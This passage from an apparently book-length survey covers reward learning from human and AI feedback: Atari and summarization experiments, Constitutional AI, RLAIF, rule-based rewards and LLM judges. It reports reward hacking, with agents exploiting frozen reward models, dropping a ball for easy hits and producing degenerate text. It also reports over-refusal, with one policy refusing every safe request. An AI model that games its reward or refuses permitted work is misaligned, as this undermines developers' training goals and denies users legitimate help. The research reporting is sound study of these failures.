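Comparisons are a slow way to tell a system what to do, since each answer conveys at most about one bit of information. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) uses a rate of 750 answers an hour in its estimates, at which a labeler provides a few hundred bits an hour. Comparisons also help little until the agent does something worth comparing. In games such as Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that moves at random almost never scores, and a labeler who sees two clips of it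 achieving nothing has no reason to prefer either.

Ibarz and colleagues started with demonstrations. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate these, then trained on a reward model learned from 1,133 to 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic. Even with 1,133 comparisons, the agent beat pure imitation in seven games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The paper reports superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, although its human standard for Pong was an expert who lost by eight points on average.

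In their most informative experiment, they froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though the reward model had already learned from all 6,800 comparisons and had just produced a successful agent. The new agent found behavior that the reward model scored very highly but that lowered the real score. The reward model had been adequate for training the first agent, but the second reached situations where the model was wrong, and no labeler was there to correct it.

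Ibarz and colleagues point to a weakness of comparisons that may have allowed this. Comparing a clip worth 10 points with one worth 11 produces the same label as comparing it with one worth 100, so the model learns the sizes of rewards only indirectly. They also found that the learned reward tracked the score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and that agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment.

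When labeling continued during training, performance sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, but the researchers found no lasting exploitation. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips, and the annotator could mark it as bad. This supports the fourth premise, that a small number of additional labels can repair failures. But the clips were less than two seconds long, and in most runs the annotator was a program with access to the true score. Exploits that are difficult to recognize would have been a harder test.

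In the runs with human labels, annotators mislabeled 5% to 10% of pairs, which did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge. Their ideas about good play did more damage. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized dying, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so under the reward model trained on their labels, the agent could increase its reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

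### From games to text

A year later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2. Labelers chose the best of four pieces of text rather than the better of two clips. The first tasks were to continue a story cheerfully or with vivid physical description. Training on 5,000 choices per task produced policies that labelers preferred to the original model 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Labelers also preferred the cheerful policy 77% of the time over one trained on the scores of an existing classifier that recognized positive Amazon reviews.

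That classifier provided an early example of how training a language model on an imperfect reward can fail. When the team optimized against it without a KL penalty, the policy wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" regardless of how the story began. The classifier rated these outputs 99.97% positive on average.

A programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favored text that was fluent but would get low ratings. Labelers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run.

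Summaries took many more labels, up to 60,000 each for Reddit posts and news articles, and the results were harder to interpret. Labelers preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news, but the policy was mostly copying. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, and its main skill was skipping irrelevant openings. Labelers slightly preferred summaries that simply copied the first three sentences of the text to the policy's.

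Copying's one real advantage was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, but that doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers judged accuracy by whether a sentence appeared in the source, since this is quick to check and copied sentences are usually true.

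Agreement was low enough to make this plausible. The researchers agreed with one another on about 61% of choices between four Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the labelers on only 38% according to the paper's appendix, or 46% according to its main text. The reward model and the policy had both worked as intended, but the first premise had failed. The policy's win rate couldn't reveal that failure because the same pool of labelers produced both the training labels and the evaluation.

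The team also compared collecting labels throughout training with collecting the same number beforehand on the original model's outputs. The timing made no difference for story continuations. For summaries, labelers preferred the policy with ongoing labels on 64% of Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% of news articles. The summary results agree with the Atari results but are much weaker evidence. Individual runs varied so much that the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

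Continuous collection also made label quality hard to control. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, tested them with questions whose answers it already knew. The test questions used text from the original model, so they became easier to tell apart from the real questions as the policy changed. By the time the company identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The researchers concluded that it was better to collect labels in large batches and check each one before training on it.

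### Summaries with closer supervision of labelers

Stiennon and colleagues trained labelers on practice comparisons with explanations, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the poorest performers. They paid by the hour, which removed one incentive to hurry. Labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

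Training on the resulting 64,832 comparisons greatly improved the summaries. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the advantage came from the feedback-trained policies writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

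The improvement also carried over to material the labelers had not rated. Without any training on news, the larger policy summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on them. The larger reward model predicted labelers' choices between news summaries 66.5% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). This is good evidence for the second premise, although the task was still summarization.

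Taking the majority label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but it tripled the number of labels per comparison, so the researchers usually collected only one. On this task, discarding the labels that labelers were less confident about made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the less reliable labelers did not help either.

Collecting more labels improved accuracy modestly. The team trained reward models of several sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, the three doublings from 8,000 to 64,000 added a little over three points, and another point would have required about as many new labels as the whole project had collected. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points and needed no new labels.

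### An early over-optimization curve

The same project produced one of the first measurements of over-optimization in a language model. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers' preference for the summaries fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually people liked the higher-scoring summaries less.

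The reward model in this test had learned from about 47,000 comparisons, which was not a small number for the time. But the paper's inventory of those comparisons suggests that few involved heavily optimized text. The most optimized summaries that people rated came from best-of-63 selection, with a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, while the policies in the test reached 250 nats.

For the final reward model, the team added nearly 18,000 comparisons. More than 8,000 of these were between summaries from policies that had moved 9.4 or 19 nats from their starting point. The final policies stopped at 14 and 18 nats, about as far as the policies whose summaries had been labeled. The paper doesn't isolate the effect of these labels, so it is unclear how much they helped and how much it helped to stop training in time.

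The final reward model was good at detecting some small errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger version of the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But the reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76% of the time.

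### How much the experiments established

By 2020, researchers had shown that a reward model trained on fewer than a thousand comparisons could teach a simulated robot a new movement, and that tens of thousands of comparisons could improve summaries beyond what imitation achieved. Over the same period, the number of automatic scores per human label fell. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model scored about 9,000 moments of play per label. Ziegler and colleagues generated 400 story continuations or 33 summaries per label, and Stiennon and colleagues generated about 15 summaries. Moments of play and summaries are different units, but text clearly required more human judgment.

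None of these projects measured how many human labels a reward model saves, since none trained a policy on direct human scores for comparison. The closest test for language came from Ziegler and colleagues, who used the Amazon classifier in place of human labelers. A reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices did nearly as well as using the classifier to score all 2 million outputs. This would be a 33- to 100-fold reduction in labels, or less if direct scoring had reached the same quality with fewer than 2 million scores. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to test whether labelers could have helped more by writing good summaries for the model to imitate, but they could not afford the comparison.

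The experiments had already shown that the first and third premises could fail. Labelers had rewarded copying and cautious play, and agents had exploited reward models that nobody was updating. Fresh labels seemed to be the remedy for outdated reward models, but labeling becomes harder as the policy improves. Researchers on the summary project agreed with one another on about 80% of comparisons between a human-written summary and one from the imitation-trained model. When both summaries came from the same policy after reinforcement learning, they agreed on about 65%, compared with 50% by chance.

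## Replacing human labels with AI labels

A developer who cannot afford more labelers can ask a language model the same question and record its answer as an AI label. Researchers call training on such labels reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The 2026 statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's textbook of the same title) describes RLAIF as a substitution in which the reward model learns the probability that a language model would prefer an output instead of the probability that a person would. The important questions are how far these two probabilities differ and how the difference affects the policy.

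### From a prompt to a soft label

The prompt contains instructions or a principle, the post, and two summaries marked 1 and 2. It ends where the answer should go. The developer takes the probabilities that the language model gives "1" and "2" as the next token and divides each by their sum.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* includes a post from someone who wants the adoption fee back for kittens that turned out to have a parasite, along with a three-sentence summary and a shorter one of two sentences. Suppose the model gives "1", the longer summary, a probability of 0.60 and "2" a probability of 0.20. Dividing 0.60 by the sum of the two, 0.80, gives the longer summary a score of 0.75. Language models often favor an output because of its position, so the developer swaps the summaries and asks again. If the longer summary now scores 0.55, its two scores average 0.65, which is used as a soft label, meaning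 a probability rather than a choice.

If q is the soft label and d is the gap between the reward model's two scores, the loss becomes

loss = −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(d)).

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, which for the kittens means a gap of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. With a hard label of 1, a wider gap would always lower the loss.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 model chose the same position for 18% of pairs when the two responses were swapped, and the smallest did so for 56%. Averaging the results from both orders moves the labels for these pairs toward 0.5, so the reward model learns little from them.

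Asking the model to explain its view before answering also raised its agreement with human labels on summaries, from 76.1% to 77.5%, and more detailed instructions raised it to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions, without the explanation step, lowered agreement to 69.8%. The paper compares the 78% with the 73% to 77% agreement among people on the same dataset. This comparison favors the model, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the labeler had been confident.

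### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic using human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. In the first of two stages, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to draw out harmful responses. It then criticized its answer according to a written principle and rewrote it, four times in all. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

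In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a pretrained language model judged which was less harmful, using one of 16 principles drawn at random for each pair. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." This produced 182,831 AI comparisons. The team combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

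Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, but they were harder to get when the judge wrote out its reasoning first. By the end of its reasoning, the judge had usually settled on one answer, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The team therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the loss above, this keeps the target gap to at most ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

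Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in more than 18,000 exchanges. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained with AI labels less harmful than those trained with human harmlessness labels. But the two sets of labels reflected different goals. The workers who supplied the older human labels had simply chosen the less harmful response, which probably rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that." For the new tests, the team told workers to prefer a response that engaged with the question if both were equally harmless. The experiment therefore shows how easily a developer can change the goal by rewriting a few sentences, but it leaves open whether the AI labels were more accurate than human labels collected under the same instructions would have been.

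Bai and colleagues checked the judge's accuracy on a set of 438 comparisons of their own. A 52-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering was almost as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The team expected larger models to match those reward models.

The 16 principles replaced the human harmlessness labels, but the method still relied on human judgment. People had written 42,496 of the prompts. The model that rewrote the answers had been trained on human helpfulness labels, and it was also the judge in the runs with written reasoning. Even the plain pretrained judge had learned what "ethical" and "polite" mean from text that people wrote. In effect, Constitutional AI reuses judgments that people had already made for another purpose. The new labels cost very little if the developer already has a model trained on those judgments.

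Bai and colleagues also argue that principles are more transparent than labels, since nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarize what they reward. The principles themselves are more transparent, but what training rewards also depends on how the judge interprets words like "harmful" in each case, which a list of principles doesn't show.

### AI and human labels on the same comparisons

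*RLAIF vs. RLHF* compared human and AI labels more directly. The researchers took existing human comparisons for three tasks (summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue) and had PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then trained a small policy against each.

People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the AI-label policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, neither significantly different from an even split. Part of the improvement in summaries came from their length, and after correcting for it, the win rates against the starting policy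 fell to 59% and 61%. For harmless dialogue, people judged 88% of the AI-label policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the starting policy.

The reward models trained on AI labels did this well even though they were worse at predicting people's choices. Their accuracy was 74.2% on summaries and 67.8% on helpful dialogue, compared with 79.3% and 76.0% for the models trained on human labels. Some gap is natural, because the human-label models had trained on the same kind of labels as the test. But between two sets of AI labels, the one that produced the more accurate reward model also produced the worse policy. Labels from a simple prompt gave a reward model with 77.9% accuracy, and labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning gave one with 74.2%, but people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the second model 59% of the time. This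 is a single pair of policies, but it suggests that accuracy on held-out labels, the usual test of the second premise, can be a poor guide to which reward model to train on.

At the paper's estimated prices, AI labels for the roughly 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500, compared with $62,000 for human labels. The AI price includes judging each pair twice, once in each order.

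### Distilling the judge or consulting it every time

A reward model trained on a larger judge's labels is a distilled reward model. The developer can also skip training a reward model and have the judge score every output during training. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* tested this direct version by having the judge rate summaries from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a 6 a probability of 0.2, a 7 a probability of 0.5 and an 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. The paper then rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1 for use as rewards.

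With the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge, people preferred summaries from a policy trained with direct scoring to the starting policy's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a policy trained with a reward model distilled from the same judge. Direct scoring won 60% of head-to-head comparisons, or 56% after a correction for length. The researchers attribute its advantage to avoiding distillation and staleness, which sets in when the policy moves away from the outputs the reward model learned from. Another possible explanation is that this judge, which chose by position in 56% of pairs, can't make that mistake when it rates one summary at a time.

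An AI judge used directly doesn't become outdated in the same way, because nobody fitted it to the starting policy's outputs. It can still misjudge outputs, as Ye and Benton's judge did when it had only the expert's instructions.

Distillation can lose accuracy because the reward model adds its own errors to the judge's, but it can also remove some of the judge's errors. The smallest PaLM 2 agreed with 62.7% of human labels on summaries, while a reward model trained on its labels agreed with 66.4%. The two figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough. The reward model may have done better because the judge's inconsistent errors partly cancel when a model fits thousands of its labels, though it would still learn any errors the judge makes consistently.

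The main advantage of distillation is that it takes less computing power. To label 92,000 pairs in both orders, the judge has to answer 184,000 times, and the developer can reuse the reward model in every later run. The policy in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* went through about 117,000 posts eight times, so direct scoring would take roughly 935,000 answers for each run. The researchers used their smallest model for direct scoring to save computing power, whereas a developer who distills can use a much larger judge.

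Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the use of AI feedback has since expanded beyond preference labels. Developers now use the same prompting methods to evaluate finished models and to score outputs against rubrics (written lists of criteria) in tasks where no program can check the answer.

### Rules and classifiers for narrow questions

Asking which response is less harmful leaves a great deal to the judge. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, made this criticism of Constitutional AI. Working at OpenAI, they broke a sample policy on unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements, such as that the response contains a short apology, or that it criticizes the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a response. The total reward is then

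R(x, y) = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y),

where r is the score of a reward model trained only on human judgments of helpfulness. Each φ is one of these probabilities or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. There are only about 20 weights for each type of request.

The team fitted the weights without human comparisons. For each of about 6,700 prompts, it had a model write four responses with traits chosen in advance. When the assistant should refuse, the four responses were an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as scolding the user, and a response with the forbidden content. The team therefore knew the correct ranking before the model wrote anything, and it used automatic checks to confirm that each response had the intended traits. It then adjusted the weights so that, wherever possible, better responses scored at least 1 higher than worse ones. About 300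 prompts for each type of request were enough.

The researchers labeled 518 responses by hand and used the labels to improve the wording of the yes-or-no questions. Answering every question about each response took several thousand judgments. The largest grader, about the size of GPT-4, answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, and smaller ones answered 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8% correctly. An automatic classifier also decided whether the policy called for answering a request, refusing it, or declining it with sympathy. Its choice matched the human label 85% of the time when it chose "answer," and 90% and 96% of the time for the two kinds of refusal.

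For comparison, the team trained another policy on human ratings of four responses to each of the same prompts, more than 20,000 ratings in all. In a human evaluation, the two methods made different mistakes:

| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
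| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score, a kind of average of the first two columns, treats both mistakes as equally serious. A developer who considers a harmful answer much worse than a needless refusal might prefer the policy trained on human labels. On a public set of unsafe prompts, automatic grading found forbidden content in 0.2% of that policy's responses and 4% of the rule-trained policy's. Ordinary training with human ratings of only 518 responses did worse than training with rules on both kinds of mistake.

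The human-label policy in the table was the team's second attempt. The first refused every safe request in the evaluation. The labelers had followed their instructions, but only a third of the safe requests in the data came with an example of a refusal rated badly, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost the same as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues argue that any method that turns rules into comparisons runs this risk, whether people or models do the labeling, because the comparisons have to cover every rule in the right proportions. A rule written directly into the reward doesn't depend on that coverage, since it applies whenever the policy breaks it.

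When a large set of human labels exists for a narrow question, a classifier trained on them may still beat a prompted judge. Gehrmann tested whether models could tell if a summary's claims came from the source article. A model trained on human labels for this question correlated at 0.59 with people's judgments, compared with 0.50 for the best prompted judge. Two of the judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. The two judges' errors probably overlap, so asking a second judge may add less than it seems.

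### Dividing the work between people and models

Adding AI labels to human ones may not improve the trained policy. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found that a policy trained on both kinds of label beat the starting policy 71% of the time, while one trained on human labels alone beat it 74% of the time. The difference was not significant. The paper suggests that a much larger number of AI labels might have helped.

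Another approach is to ask people only about the pairs that the AI judge probably got wrong. In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels every pair and a reward model trains on those labels. The reward model's scores on its own training data then show which labels are probably wrong, and people correct those before the next round. *RLTHF* aims to match the quality of full human labeling with a fraction of the human labels. This should work best when the judge's mistakes are scattered. If the judge makes the same mistake throughout, the reward model will learn it, and its scores won't reveal the wrong labels.

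*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest such project to publish its data curation in detail. The team at Skywork AI gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources, most of them labeled by models, and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people verified some of the pairs, and the team trained a reward model on AI-labeled pairs. They then tested the reward model on the human-verified pairs. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs, and for each one it got right they retrieved fewer, depending on the model's confidence. A group of language models labeled these new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons, so the human-verified pairs made up at most 2.5% of the 40 million.

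The second stage used no new human labels. The team kept a pair if the reward model agreed with its existing label, and otherwise consulted the AI judges, again giving them human-labeled examples. They also trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified pairs as a further check. The resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven reward-model benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model. Reversing the labels of the discarded pairs and adding them back raised the average to 88.6, so many of those labels had probably been wrong.

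The human labels had a large effect for their number. In tests on the first round, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the benchmark average by 0.1 points, while filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labeled examples added 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues could not afford to use the latest reasoning models as judges on this scale, so better judges might narrow the gap.

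The benefit also depended on how the labelers worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points, which is within the variation of up to 0.6 points that the team found between batches of data. Giving labelers notes on what a good response to each prompt should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points. The gain reached 3.2 points when they also followed the full protocol, which required them to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult language models on other questions, but had to make the final decision themselves.

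## Language models as judges

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, with a carefully written prompt to label its summary pairs. Developers now also train models specifically to judge, and some judges can search the web or run code before deciding. Human judgment enters these designs at different points, and some need far more computation per verdict than others.

### Four kinds of judge

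A scalar reward model, such as the one behind InstructGPT, reads an output once and computes a number. A prompted judge is a language model that writes an assessment by following written instructions, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer (a good answer to compare against). A trained generative judge also writes an assessment, but a developer has fine-tuned it on labels to make its assessments more accurate. A judge with tools gathers evidence before it decides.

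A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it reads or writes, so token counts allow a fair comparison between models of the same size. The counts below are illustrative and assume a question and answer totaling 1,000 tokens.

| Judge | Where human judgment enters | Tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Thousands of labels | 1,000 read |
| Prompted judge | Instructions, rubric, reference answer, the model's earlier training | 1,500 read, up to 500 written |
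| Trained generative judge | The same, plus the labels used to fine-tune it | 1,000 read and 500 written, times the number of runs |
| Judge with tools | The same as a prompted judge, plus the documents and tests it consults | Often many thousands, plus the cost of running the tools |

A model writes more slowly than it reads because it has to produce tokens one at a time. A single verdict costs little. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 judge models, ranging from $0.15 to $5 per million tokens read. At those prices, reading 1,500 tokens costs between about 0.02 and 0.75 cents.

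*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why some judges need tools. An AI agent's claim to have fixed a bug may look convincing even though the program still fails, and the judge has to run the program to find out. A judge may also need to look up whether a recommended dosage matches current prescribing information. When the researchers compared five such judges on three benchmarks, the gains were uneven, perhaps because a judge can settle many benchmark questions by reading alone.

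### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of prompted judges. For MT-Bench, the researchers wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, math and coding, and collected answers from six chatbots. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. On the Chatbot Arena website, visitors put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better answer. The site gathered around 30,000 votes in a month, and the researchers tested judges on 3,000 of them.

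On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Together these made up about a third of the votes used to compare GPT-4 with people. With them included and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, GPT-4's agreement with people fell to 66%, about the same as agreement between people (63% to 67%).

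GPT-4's agreement with people also rose with the gap in quality between the chatbots, from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The lower figure is probably the better guide to training, where a judge compares outputs from a single policy.

To measure position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46%, and Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first 75% of the time. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

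The evidence on self-preference was weaker. GPT-4's answers had a 10% higher win rate when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and Claude-v1's had a 25% higher win rate when Claude-v1 judged them. But GPT-3.5 did not favor its own answers, and the researchers considered their data too limited to settle the question.

GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to math problems that it could solve on its own. With the ordinary prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 trials. When it had to solve the problem before grading, it failed in 6, often because it repeated a mistake from the answer it was grading. When it solved the problem in a separate prompt and then received its own solution as a reference answer, it failed in 3.

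### Biases in newer judges

Norman and colleagues repeated many of these measurements in March and April 2026, with about 541,000 judgments from their 21 models. They showed every pair in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favored the first answer. The bias was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when rerun, so repeating a test won't reveal a bias that is the same every time.

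Newer judges predict the MT-Bench votes no better than GPT-4 did in 2023. The best of the 21 judges matched 85% of the votes, the same as GPT-4, probably because the votes are too noisy for anyone to predict much better. Progress is clearer on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. GPT-4o, from 2024, judged 67% of its items correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96%.

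Norman and colleagues argue that percentage agreement makes judges look better than they are, and recommend Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often the judge's verdicts match the human votes, and p_e is how often they would match by luck. They find that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a κ of only about 0.48. Chance alone can't explain so large a drop, since with two equally common answers, 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the 85% excludes and κ apparently includes. If "first," "second" and "tie" are equally common, a κ of 0.48 corresponds to 65% agreement, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. Judges seem to be good at picking the winner when people see one, and much worse at recognizing when two answers are equally good.

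The evidence on length bias conflicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the answers (below 0.011 for all 21 models). In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges of images and text, some judges strongly favored a wordier version of the same answer. Tests that pad an answer without adding anything are probably more informative than correlations across ordinary answers, where the longer answer may also be better.

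Self-preference also varies. Judges in *MM-JudgeBias* tended to score their own outputs higher, but those in *Judging the Judges* sometimes favored model families other than their own.

### Training a judge to write its assessments

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter judge called DeepSeek-GRM (generative reward model). Given a question and one or more responses, it writes principles suited to the question, uses them to critique the responses, and scores each one from 1 to 10.

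In the first stage of training, a language model judged each labeled example several times. The team discarded assessments that reached the wrong verdict, along with examples that the model always judged correctly, and fine-tuned the judge on the rest. In the second stage, the team trained the judge with reinforcement learning. When comparing responses, the judge received a reward of +1 if it gave the highest score to the response labeled best, and −1 otherwise. The reward depends only on the final scores, so a poorly reasoned critique that reaches the right verdict gets the same reward as a sound one.

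A scalar reward model gives the same output the same score every time. A generative judge can write a different assessment on each run, so developers can run it several times and add up the scores. With one run, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9% accuracy across four sets of benchmark comparisons. Eight runs raised this to 70.6% and 32 runs to 71.0%. The team also trained a scalar reward model to predict which assessments were correct and kept the half it rated highest, which raised accuracy to 72.0% with eight runs and 72.8% with 32.

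The gain from extra computation is smaller than it appears from these numbers, because the 67.9% comes from a run in which the judge chose its words partly at random. When it always chose the most probable token, a single run reached 69.9%. Relative to that run, 32 runs added only 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter. At the illustrative counts above, 32 runs would take 48,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for a scalar reward model of the same size.

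A scalar reward model trained on compatible data averaged 68.6%. It scored higher than a single run of DeepSeek-GRM on questions with verifiable answers (66.7% versus 59.8%), but much lower on RMB, another of the benchmarks (57.9% versus 69.0%). The team did not use the judge to train a policy, leaving that for future work.

### Rubrics as rewards

A developer can also make a judge's task easier by giving it a separate checklist for every prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write these checklists for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Each contained 7 to 20 criteria, and the model that wrote them could see a reference answer. It marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid), and the researchers gave these categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The reward is

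r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k),

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 if not. Pitfalls are worded so that avoiding the mistake counts as meeting the criterion.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn, and the checklist has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
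| Says when to see a doctor (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests a clean, loose covering (optional) | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids recommending butter (pitfall) | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 2.0/2.9 = 0.69 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |

Answer A scores higher despite recommending butter on a burn. An empty answer would earn 0.9/2.9, or 0.31, for not recommending butter. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle, and they got their best results by having the judge read the whole checklist and give a single rating from 1 to 10. This also takes one verdict per response instead of 7 to 20.

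In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, during training. Giving the judge a checklist improved the trained model's scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, relative to training on the judge's ratings without a checklist. HealthBench grades medical conversations against criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may reflect its particular preferences.

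In another experiment, the researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written checklists of criteria. The policy trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%, and showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Checklists written by a model gave 32.0% when it had no reference answers and 35.9% when it did. The physicians' checklists gave 34.8%, so a language model could apparently write the checklists in place of physicians if it had a good reference answer.

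Rubrics can also help when a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that such a check does not measure the quality of the reasoning, which a rubric can reward separately.

### Do judges notice a change in quality?

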